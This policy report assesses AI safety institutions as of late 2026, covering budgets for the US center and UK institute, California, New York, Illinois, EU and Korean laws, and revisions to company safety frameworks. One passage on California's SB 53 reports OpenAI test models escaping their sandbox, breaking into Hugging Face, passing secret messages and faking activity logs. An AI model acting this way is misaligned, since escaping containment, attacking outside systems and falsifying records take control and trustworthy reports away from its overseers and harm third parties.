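Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a budget. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The government was running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps spending largely at 2026 levels, which expires on 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, judged another continuing resolution the most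 likely outcome. The White House budget office has asked for one lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), and some Democrats prefer February.

The House and Senate have both drafted bills that would fund NIST. The House version would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested, but would keep the manufacturing program. Senate appropriators released their version on 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the bill's total at $81.1 billion, up from $78 billion for the same agencies in 2026. That total is too broad to show how funding would change for an office that receives about one eight-thousandth of it.

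The center has so far received neither its requested increase nor a new cut. A temporary funding law lasting until the end of March would cover half the fiscal year, and the center would spend about $5 million in that time at its old rate. If Congress then granted the full $28 million, the center would have $23 million left for the remaining six months and would need to spend more than four times as fast. A small office could not hire that quickly, so an increase granted in the spring might not show up in its headcount until 2028.

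Temporary funding laws can include exceptions for programs that cannot wait. The White House list for this one includes NASA's Artemis moon program, missile defense, submarines and wildfires. An exception for the center would be a stronger sign of priority than the annual budget request, because it would take effect within weeks and would have to compete with a short list of urgent items.

### The UK institute: less money, promised for longer

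The UK institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, publishes its spending plans several years ahead. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years to 2029/30. According to a footnote, the money is meant "to maintain current operations".

In cash this is a cut of £6 million a year, or 9 percent. Inflation makes it larger, and the formula for the loss of purchasing power after n years at an annual inflation rate π is

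real cut = 1 − (60 / 66) / (1 + π)^n

British officials use the GDP deflator, a price index for the whole economy, to convert budgets into constant prices. Its values for future years are forecasts that change with each official update, so showing a range is safest. If prices rise 2 percent a year, roughly what official forecasts tend to assume for later years, the 2029/30 budget would be worth £55.4 million in 2025/26 prices, a real cut of 16 percent. At 3 percent, it would be worth £53.3 million, a cut of 19 percent. Keeping pace with 2 percent inflation would have taken about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than the £240 million planned.

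A 16 percent fall in the budget seems hard to reconcile with maintaining current operations. The 2025/26 budget may have included one-off costs, such as equipment, or officials may expect savings. Actual spending in the two years would help distinguish between these explanations. DSIT warns that its figures are "a guide" and may not match actual spending, because it plans to move money between years and away from programs that underspend.

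The cut looks more deliberate in the context of the wider budget, because DSIT's total research spending will grow in real terms over the period. Of the nine organizations and programs in the department's published table, only the institute and the UK's contribution to EU programs will receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. Funding for the national measurement system, the nearest British equivalent to NIST's traditional work, will rise from £130 million to £145 million.

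Still, the UK institute has a budget figure for each of the next four years, which the US center lacks. This lets it offer longer contracts and plan research that takes more than a year. The plan also extends beyond the next general election, due by August 2029, so if the government changes, the final year will test whether the funding survives. On the evidence so far, British ministers have secured the institute's continued operation with slightly less money in real terms. That fits institutionalization better than abandonment, although the cut counts against any claim that the institute is expanding.

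### Is the UK budget six times or eight times larger?

Transformer reported in 2026 that the UK institute had "almost six times" the center's funding. The Associated Press story on ABC News put the center's funding at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Both can be right because Transformer counts the center's appropriation and its loan, $15 million in all, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation. The British figure also depends on the year.

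Assuming an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the possible ratios are:

| UK budget | Divided by $10M (appropriation only) | Divided by $15M (with loan) |
|---|---|---|
| £66M in 2025/26, or about $88M | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| £60M in 2026/27, or about $80M | 8.0 | 5.3 |

"Almost six" matches the top right figure and one-eighth matches the bottom left. This suggests that Transformer used the British budget for 2025/26 and the Associated Press the one for 2026/27. Neither choice is wrong, since the US fiscal year 2026 overlapped with each British year for six months.

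The end of the loan affects the ratio more than the choice of year does. Eight to one in Britain's favor better describes the period since October 2026. An observer who compared Transformer's ratio with this later one could conclude that Britain had pulled ahead, when its budget had fallen and the center's loan had expired. If Congress granted the requested $28 million, the ratio would drop to just under three to one.

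Ratios of this kind also ignore the size of the two countries. IFP calculated that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to the center as Britain does. The result depends on what "total government budget" includes. Using about £1.3 trillion of public spending for Britain and $7 trillion of federal spending for the US gives roughly $350 million. The gap between the countries is very large on either figure, but the higher one should be quoted with its assumptions.

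### How many people, and which people

An institute's budget pays for computing, contracts and grants as well as staff, so headcounts are a useful check on it. According to Transformer, the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the center. If its funding is almost six times the center's, the UK institute has up to twice as much money per employee, and it may pass part of the difference on to outside researchers.

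IFP's cost estimates allow a rough calculation of how many people the center can afford. IFP assumes $350,000 a year for each employee, including benefits and other costs on top of a salary of $195,200. It adds 10 percent for overhead, then 10 percent of the new total for contracts and 8 percent for computing. The full cost of one employee is therefore

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

At this cost per person, $10 million supports about 22 people, $15 million about 33, $28 million about 62 and $84 million about 185. These are estimates, not actual staff counts. IFP applies one salary to everybody, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, and other agencies can lend people who never appear on the center's payroll. Even so, the calculation shows that the office must be small and that losing a few experts could end a line of work.

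For the same reason, the number of technical staff matters more than the total. IFP assumes six to ten technical employees for each support employee, which it considers typical of comparable organizations, including the UK institute. At that ratio, 19 or 20 of the center's 22 affordable positions would be technical. An office could replace half its researchers with press officers and trade specialists and report an unchanged headcount. That would be good evidence of conversion, but an observer looking only at the total would miss it.

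The evidence on the center's technical staff is mixed. Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that the center's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. A specialist like him would probably leave an office that had stopped doing serious work. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had "experienced departures". Departures are normal in an office that competes with AI companies for staff, and Kratsios told Congress that recruiting such people was difficult. They become evidence of decline when the vacancies stay open or when the people who leave cite the same reason.

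Director turnover is easier to establish. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he took over the center. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By early November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director.

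An acting director is weak evidence of abandonment by itself. The UK institute appointed an interim director, a former chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, in September 2025. A month later, its parent department published a budget for the rest of the decade. The reason for the American vacancy is stronger evidence. If the government removes a qualified director partly because of a former employer, the next candidate has cause to doubt that expertise will protect the job. The American center also enters negotiations over its 2027 budget without a leader of its own.

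The center's senior staff may shrink further. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had asked six months earlier to help manage the center. If the center has 22 employees, the three are about 14 percent of its staff. The payroll could show three departures, or no change if the Commerce Department still formally employed them. To interpret the headcount, an observer would need to know whether the three still worked on testing and whether anyone had taken over their old duties.

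### The EU AI Office and two smaller institutes

Unlike the US and UK institutes, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act as well as studying models. When the Commission presented the office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees, about six times the 22 people the US center's appropriation could support. But only one of the office's units is devoted to safety, and the office's staff includes lawyers, economists, and people who promote the use of AI in European industry and public services. Comparing the office with the UK institute would require the number of technical specialists who examine general-purpose models, plus the number of lawyers who can act on what they find.

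The 140 positions are also only planned, equivalent to a request in the American process. The plan is a fair baseline because it dates from shortly before December 2024. The test is how many positions the Commission has filled. Unfilled technical positions would be a warning sign even if the AI Act remained unchanged, because enforcement depends on staff who can challenge a developer's account of its own model.

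Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million (around US$7 million) a year, from an economy less than a tenth the size of the American one. The five-year term is a more useful indicator than the amount, since it runs beyond the 2025 Canadian election.

Singapore's government set up its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024, so the S$50 million was not new money for AI safety. Changes in the center's spending and staff after 2024 are a better measure. Other governments have also created institutes by giving existing bodies a new title, so lists of institutes and their announced budgets tend to exaggerate the field's growth.

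### Testing for drift

The center's appropriation was already $10 million a year in 2024 and stayed flat as more companies signed testing agreements, so funding per company with an agreement fell by 60 percent. Counting the loan, it fell by 73 percent, from $7.5 million in fiscal 2025 to $2 million since October 2026.

Growth in the developers' own activity would give a larger figure. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four to five times a year. If that pace had held for two years after December 2024, that computing power would have grown 16 to 25 times while the center's appropriation did not grow. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because a model that takes 20 times as much computing to train does not take 20 times as much work to test.

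IFP's account of testing suggests that the work per model could either fall or rise. Much of the effort goes into building the tests, which can then run for years before they need a major update, so the work of examining each additional model should decline. But testers also have to find the setup that brings out a model's full abilities, and they may have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem or exploited a flaw in the test. Both tasks probably take longer as models become more capable.

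An estimate of what the center's duties cost avoids some of these difficulties. IFP estimated that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year, and one that could carry out all its assigned tasks $84 million. The $10 million appropriation covers 38 percent of the minimal version and 12 percent of the full version. IFP campaigns for a larger center and signed the letter to appropriators, so its estimate is not neutral. Still, the administration's own request of $28 million is close to IFP's minimum. The administration prepared that request before Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how far models' ability to carry out cyberattacks had advanced, so an estimate made after those releases would presumably be higher.

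The American budget process also makes unintended drift likely. Congress funded fiscal 2025 through a temporary law that it extended for the whole year, and fiscal 2027 has begun the same way. Such laws repeat the previous year's amounts, so in two of the last three years the center's funding level was mostly carried over rather than based on a judgment about what testing requires.

The executive branch could act on this without waiting for a full budget. IFP argues that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70 percent of the agency's main research account, and that the Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-time expenses. Using the research account is harder than IFP implies, because of the "up to" $10 million ceiling and the need for committee approval, but the department can ask for that approval. A request to move existing money to the center would be stronger evidence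 of commitment than a proposal for next year, because another NIST program would have to lose the same amount. If the White House kept describing testing as urgent but made no such request during a full year of temporary funding, drift would be the right description of the center's budget, whatever the administration had proposed for it.

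## Checking which laws are in force and enforced

Laws pass through stages much as budgets do, and the early stages again attract most of the attention. A bill makes the news when a legislator introduces it and again when a governor signs it. The day on which companies must start to comply may come two years later and pass unnoticed. To find out whether a law supports a practice, an observer can place it on a ladder according to the furthest stage it has reached:

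- Proposed: a legislator has introduced the text or circulated a draft, which binds nobody.
- Enacted: the legislature has passed the law, and the executive has signed it if it needs a signature.
- In effect: the date has arrived from which companies must comply.
- Enforceable: a named body can now punish a breach. Some laws delay this power until a year or more after the duties begin.
- Enforced: that body has used its power through an order, a fine or a lawsuit. An open investigation is a step toward this rung.
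- Surviving: the main duties have come through a court challenge, or through a serious attempt to amend or override them.

A law can skip a stage, for example if a court upholds it before anyone enforces it. Reaching a late stage also doesn't show that a law covers much. It may be enforceable while no company or incident meets its thresholds, so the definitions matter as much as the dates.

### Why an executive order sits below a statute

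President Biden's order of October 2023 put reporting duties into effect faster than Congress could have. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duties after less than 15 months but left the statute in place.

The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reporting routine, but never finalized it. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because to repeal one, an agency usually has to publish its reasons, invite comments and defend the decision in court. Repealing a statute takes a vote of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber without it. An order can therefore be in effect and even enforceable, yet still be poor evidence that a practice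 will last.

Executive orders hostile to AI safety governance are also weaker than statutes. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws can instruct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some federal money, but it can't repeal a state statute. No court can enforce the September 2026 accord, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of legal force.

### Where seven rules stood in December 2026

| Rule | Furthest stage reached | What would move it up |
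|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enforceable since January 2026 | A lawsuit or penalty under the law |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A Commission order or fine |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In effect since January 2026 | The end of the government's grace period on fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Its start date, 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Its first compulsory audits, in 2028 |
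| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | The opening of the state's system for registering auditors |

Only SB 53 is in effect and was enacted after the December 2024 baseline. The EU had adopted its AI Act by then, and South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law in the last week of that month.

### California's law and the incident it missed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework.

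All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of their models. According to the National Law Review, a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full duties. Only the state attorney general can sue.

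The first allegation came within six weeks, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance, Fortune (2026) reported. The dispute concerned OpenAI's own safety commitments. The law punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, noted that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". Until a court or the attorney general settles that, allegations and denials are both weak evidence of whether a company broke the law.

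In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the law's definition of a critical incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

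One could disagree with Snow's office. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A state lawyer could argue that this was deception the test was not designed to elicit, though the higher catastrophic risk would be hard to show.

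On the state's reading of the law, OpenAI could comply fully without having to report the year's most serious known loss of control over an AI system to the state. This means-ends decoupling, in which compliance doesn't achieve the law's purpose, suggests the law is poorly designed, but it doesn't show that anybody has abandoned it.

State Senator Scott Wiener believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The bill would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress when he made the claim, so he had an interest in making it. California had no law on frontier developers at the baseline, so SB 53 is still a gain.

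*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. If so, whether the reports arrive and officials examine them is a better indicator in the law's first years than the number of fines. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her remark is more worrying than the lack of a fine because she is among the people best placed to find out.

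The state's enforcer, Attorney General Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". The announcement refers to California laws in general and doesn't present the inquiry as an SB 53 case. The subpoena shows that a state official is willing to use his powers against a frontier developer, but it doesn't count as enforcement of SB 53. A settlement under consumer protection or computer crime law wouldn't either.

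The law also has some protection against drift, because it provides for yearly recommendations on how to update it (California Governor's Office, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*). In August 2026 OpenAI itself asked the state to add rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If legislators still leave the incident definition unchanged through the 2027 session, that will count as drift.

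### Auditors without audits

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both laws regulate AI auditors, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Neither requires AI companies to undergo audits, although early coverage such as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggested otherwise.

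From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone selling a covered AI audit in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials. Hiring an auditor may reduce a developer's legal liability for harm, but neither law requires it.

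Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies. His term ends in January 2027, and his successor could withdraw the order with a signature. The two statutes would remain in force with their original deadlines.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it covers large developers and requires them to publish their safety protocols. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and the state's Department of Financial Services houses a new oversight office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that New York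 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but, unlike California, offers whistleblowers no protection. Nobody can violate the act before it takes effect, so it is not yet evidence of whether New York intends to enforce it.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on paper than the other two laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes it as having the same basic structure, plus compulsory outside audits. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York dropped the duty after fierce opposition. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, which leaves opponents more than a year to seek a delay. If the audits begin on time, that will be better evidence of institutionalization than the signing was.

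### Europe and South Korea

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

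The EU's rules apply more widely than the American ones. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Third Way, a center-left think tank in Washington, notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models case by case. CSIS found that American state bills generally define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is more than 15 times California's maximum for one violation.

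The Commission has had this power for only four months, so the absence of a fine would mean little. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. At a similar pace, the first AI fine would come in the second half of 2028. Until then, requests for information and the number of technical posts the AI Office has filled are better signs of enforcement.

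Meanwhile, the EU has postponed a different part of the act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, moved the start of one group of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and the other from August 2027 to August 2028. This is a loss against a baseline that includes adopted duties. But these duties concern how employers, banks and manufacturers use AI, and the delay left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place. The delay is stronger evidence that the EU will postpone rules under pressure than that it has given up on addressing severe risks.

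South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and providers of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care must manage the risks and keep people in charge. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must also assess and reduce safety risks over the life of the system. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act, but it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), so even after the grace period, bad publicity would deter a frontier developer more than the fine.

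### What Britain and the US center lack

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has money, staff and routine, three of the four supports for an institutionalized practice, but no statute gives it power over developers. A future government could still close it without repealing a law.

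On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the US center in law and authorize its funding through fiscal 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December. Unless Congress passes it, alone or inside a larger year-end bill, it will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

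A unanimous committee vote is weaker evidence than it appears, because committees often approve bills that never reach the floor. According to Transformer, a statute would protect the center from a hostile administration and help it attract talent. But the bill would mostly let the center continue its current work, and no company would have to act on its findings. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would give the center more authority by having it license the auditors that frontier developers would have to hire.

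### Attempts to override the states

Three of the seven rules are from California, one is from New York and one is from Illinois, so a single federal law that overrode state rules could undo most of the recent gains. No such law has passed yet. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

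The administration then tried other routes. Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute, and no court had ruled on the FTC's theory by late November.

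White House pressure can help stop a state AI bill without a court ruling. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He plans to reintroduce the bill, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

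Colorado is a less clear case. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025, so the lawsuits can't fully explain the change. The original act also dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so its weakening is little evidence about how severe risks are governed.

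The greatest threat to the states' laws comes from Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that a safety group thought the draft did too little about dangerous AI. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the three-year override. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

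In the rewrite that Trahan outlined on 19 November, this ceiling would become a floor, so more protective state rules would survive. The bill's fate now depends partly on how "more protective" would be judged. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but California protects whistleblowers and New York doesn't, so neither law is stricter in every respect. If courts had to compare whole laws, companies could challenge nearly any state's law.

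The November elections made a broad federal override of state laws much less likely. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and they report that Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes. The new majorities can refuse to pass a bill that strips states of their powers, but they can't easily pass their own bills, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. The most likely result for 2027 is that Congress passes nothing and the state laws stand.

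The states may do more. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, but that doesn't mean they will pass frontier laws. An exit poll found that AI and data centers mattered a lot to more than half of voters, but data centers also raise local disputes over electricity and water, so the poll is weak evidence of demand for AI safety governance.

### Whether the statutes only copy what companies already do

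A reasonable objection is that these laws changed little because they required what frontier developers were already doing. The best evidence for this is a CSIS comparison of nine frameworks, including six state bills, which found that the most demanding proposals failed while the modest ones that matched industry practice became law. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's requirement of a shutdown capability. Legislators usually gave way when companies objected strongly, as they did to compulsory audits in New York.

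The usual reply is that putting a practice into law makes it binding. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, while a legal duty also applies to competitors that never made the promise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

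SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them rewrite it, so the law enforces only the promises a company currently makes. KQED reported a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. SB 53 was in effect and did nothing to prevent such changes. This kind of law may even encourage companies to make vague commitments, since those are harder to violate.

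Legislators could have achieved more by copying the best existing company practices. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks against risk management standards from industries such as aviation, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

The duties to watch are those that go beyond existing practice, such as quarterly reports to the state on the risks of internal use. Illinois's audits are the clearest case, because the industry had defeated the same idea in two other states. If the audits take place in 2028 and one of them leads a developer to change something, the claim that statutes merely copy existing practice will be false for at least one state.

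### What a count of laws hides

The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These totals cover every kind of AI law, including those on deepfakes and chatbots, so they support a complaint about too many conflicting rules better than a claim that AI safety governance is thriving. CCIA published its count in November 2025, before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, so SB 53 is probably the only one of the 131 that regulates how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk.

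Counting only relevant laws helps, but the total still misleads. Of the seven rules in the table, three are in effect and two allow fines today. SB 813 and AB 1405 count as two laws but require nothing new of developers. The California, New York and Illinois statutes count as three, but they apply to largely the same few companies, so the second and third add less than the first. The count didn't change when Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one or when the EU delayed its high-risk duties. A count of enacted laws also omits Utah's bill, whose defeat is useful evidence about federal pressure.

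A better approach is to count the legal duties each developer has today that it did not have in December 2024, and note which of them an official has checked. For a large American developer, these duties include publishing a framework, sending quarterly risk summaries to California and meeting the EU's requirements for its largest models. Officials have checked few, if any, of these duties so far, and the first check may come from Bonta's investigation of OpenAI.

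## Comparing versions of company safety frameworks

SB 53 enforces only the commitments in a company's current safety framework, so changes in wording between versions matter. Company announcements don't reliably show what changed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements", while Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing models it judged high risk. Both accounts can be accurate, because a revision can strengthen some requirements and weaken others.

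### Six questions and four codes

An observer can start by rewriting each promise in the form "if a model can do X, the company will do Y, unless Z." The observer can then fill in the details by answering six questions.

- Capability threshold: what must a model be able to do before the rule applies?
- Trigger: what event obliges the company to check, and what does it do if the results are unclear?
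- Action: what does the company promise to do, and by when?
- Decision: who inside the company rules on whether a model has crossed the threshold?
- Outside check: who beyond the company sees the evidence, and may they publish their view?
- Waiver: who can set the promise aside, and on what grounds?

The observer then codes each change. "Stronger" and "weaker" describe how much the company must do, while "clearer" and "vaguer" describe how easily an outsider could recognize a breach. One change can get a code on each scale. For example, replacing "drive carefully" with "stay under 200 km/h" makes a rule clearer but weaker.

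Two people should code the frameworks separately and compare results, because many clauses can be read in more than one way. They should work from the dated texts, including the footnotes. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists every version since 2023 and provides marked-up copies for most of the small revisions, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite that most needs comparing.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

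Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 2.2 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) was the last before the company rewrote the policy as version 3.0 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Two for weapons and two for automated AI research, the lower being the work of an entry-level researcher | Two for weapons, one for automated research at a much higher level, and a new one for AI systems placed where they could commit sabotage | Weaker on research, stronger on sabotage |
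| Trigger | New tests after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of improvements; in doubt, treat the threshold as crossed | A risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models; no rule for doubt | Stronger on coverage, weaker on doubt |
| Action | Upgrade the safeguards or, failing that, withdraw the model, delete it or pause training | Delay only in two situations defined by what competitors do | Weaker |
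| Decision | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who inform the board | The same two people, but the board must approve if the case for proceeding leans on rivals' behavior | Stronger |
| Outside check | Yearly review of procedure; notice to the US government | Yearly review of procedure; public outside review in some cases; no notice to the government | Stronger on review, weaker on notice |
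| Waiver | A footnote lets Anthropic lower safeguards if a rival proceeds without them | The main text declines to promise industry-wide safeguards alone | Weaker and clearer |

The most important change is in what Anthropic promises to do. Under version 2.2, if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed Anthropic's third level of security, the company would pause training until that security was in place. Under version 3.0, it will delay a "highly capable" model in two cases. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay the model only while it keeps a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match them.

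The second condition will rarely hold. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four such competitors and Anthropic has an independent 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would then have strong evidence about all four only 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). Any requirement covering "all competitors" gets harder to meet as their number grows.

The old pledge was narrower than its reputation suggested, though. The written pause depended on security against theft, not on protection against misuse, and Anthropic wrote that its strongest restrictions "should rarely be necessary". It had never defined the fourth level of safeguards, which the most dangerous capabilities would have required. The footnote on rivals already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

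Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) largely accepted this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judging that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It added that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, includes the loss of the promise to slow or stop in a list of Anthropic's retreats. The list is reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

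GovAI is right that the new text is more candid, but that doesn't make the promise any stronger. Dropping the old pledge matters little if the company could never have kept it, but if the company might have kept it under pressure, dropping it removes what would have held the company to its word.

### Reading the timing of a revision

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. It added that this threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

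In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. In May 2025 it changed its third level of security so that the level no longer had to prevent theft by several more kinds of insider. Eight days later it applied that level to a model for the first time.

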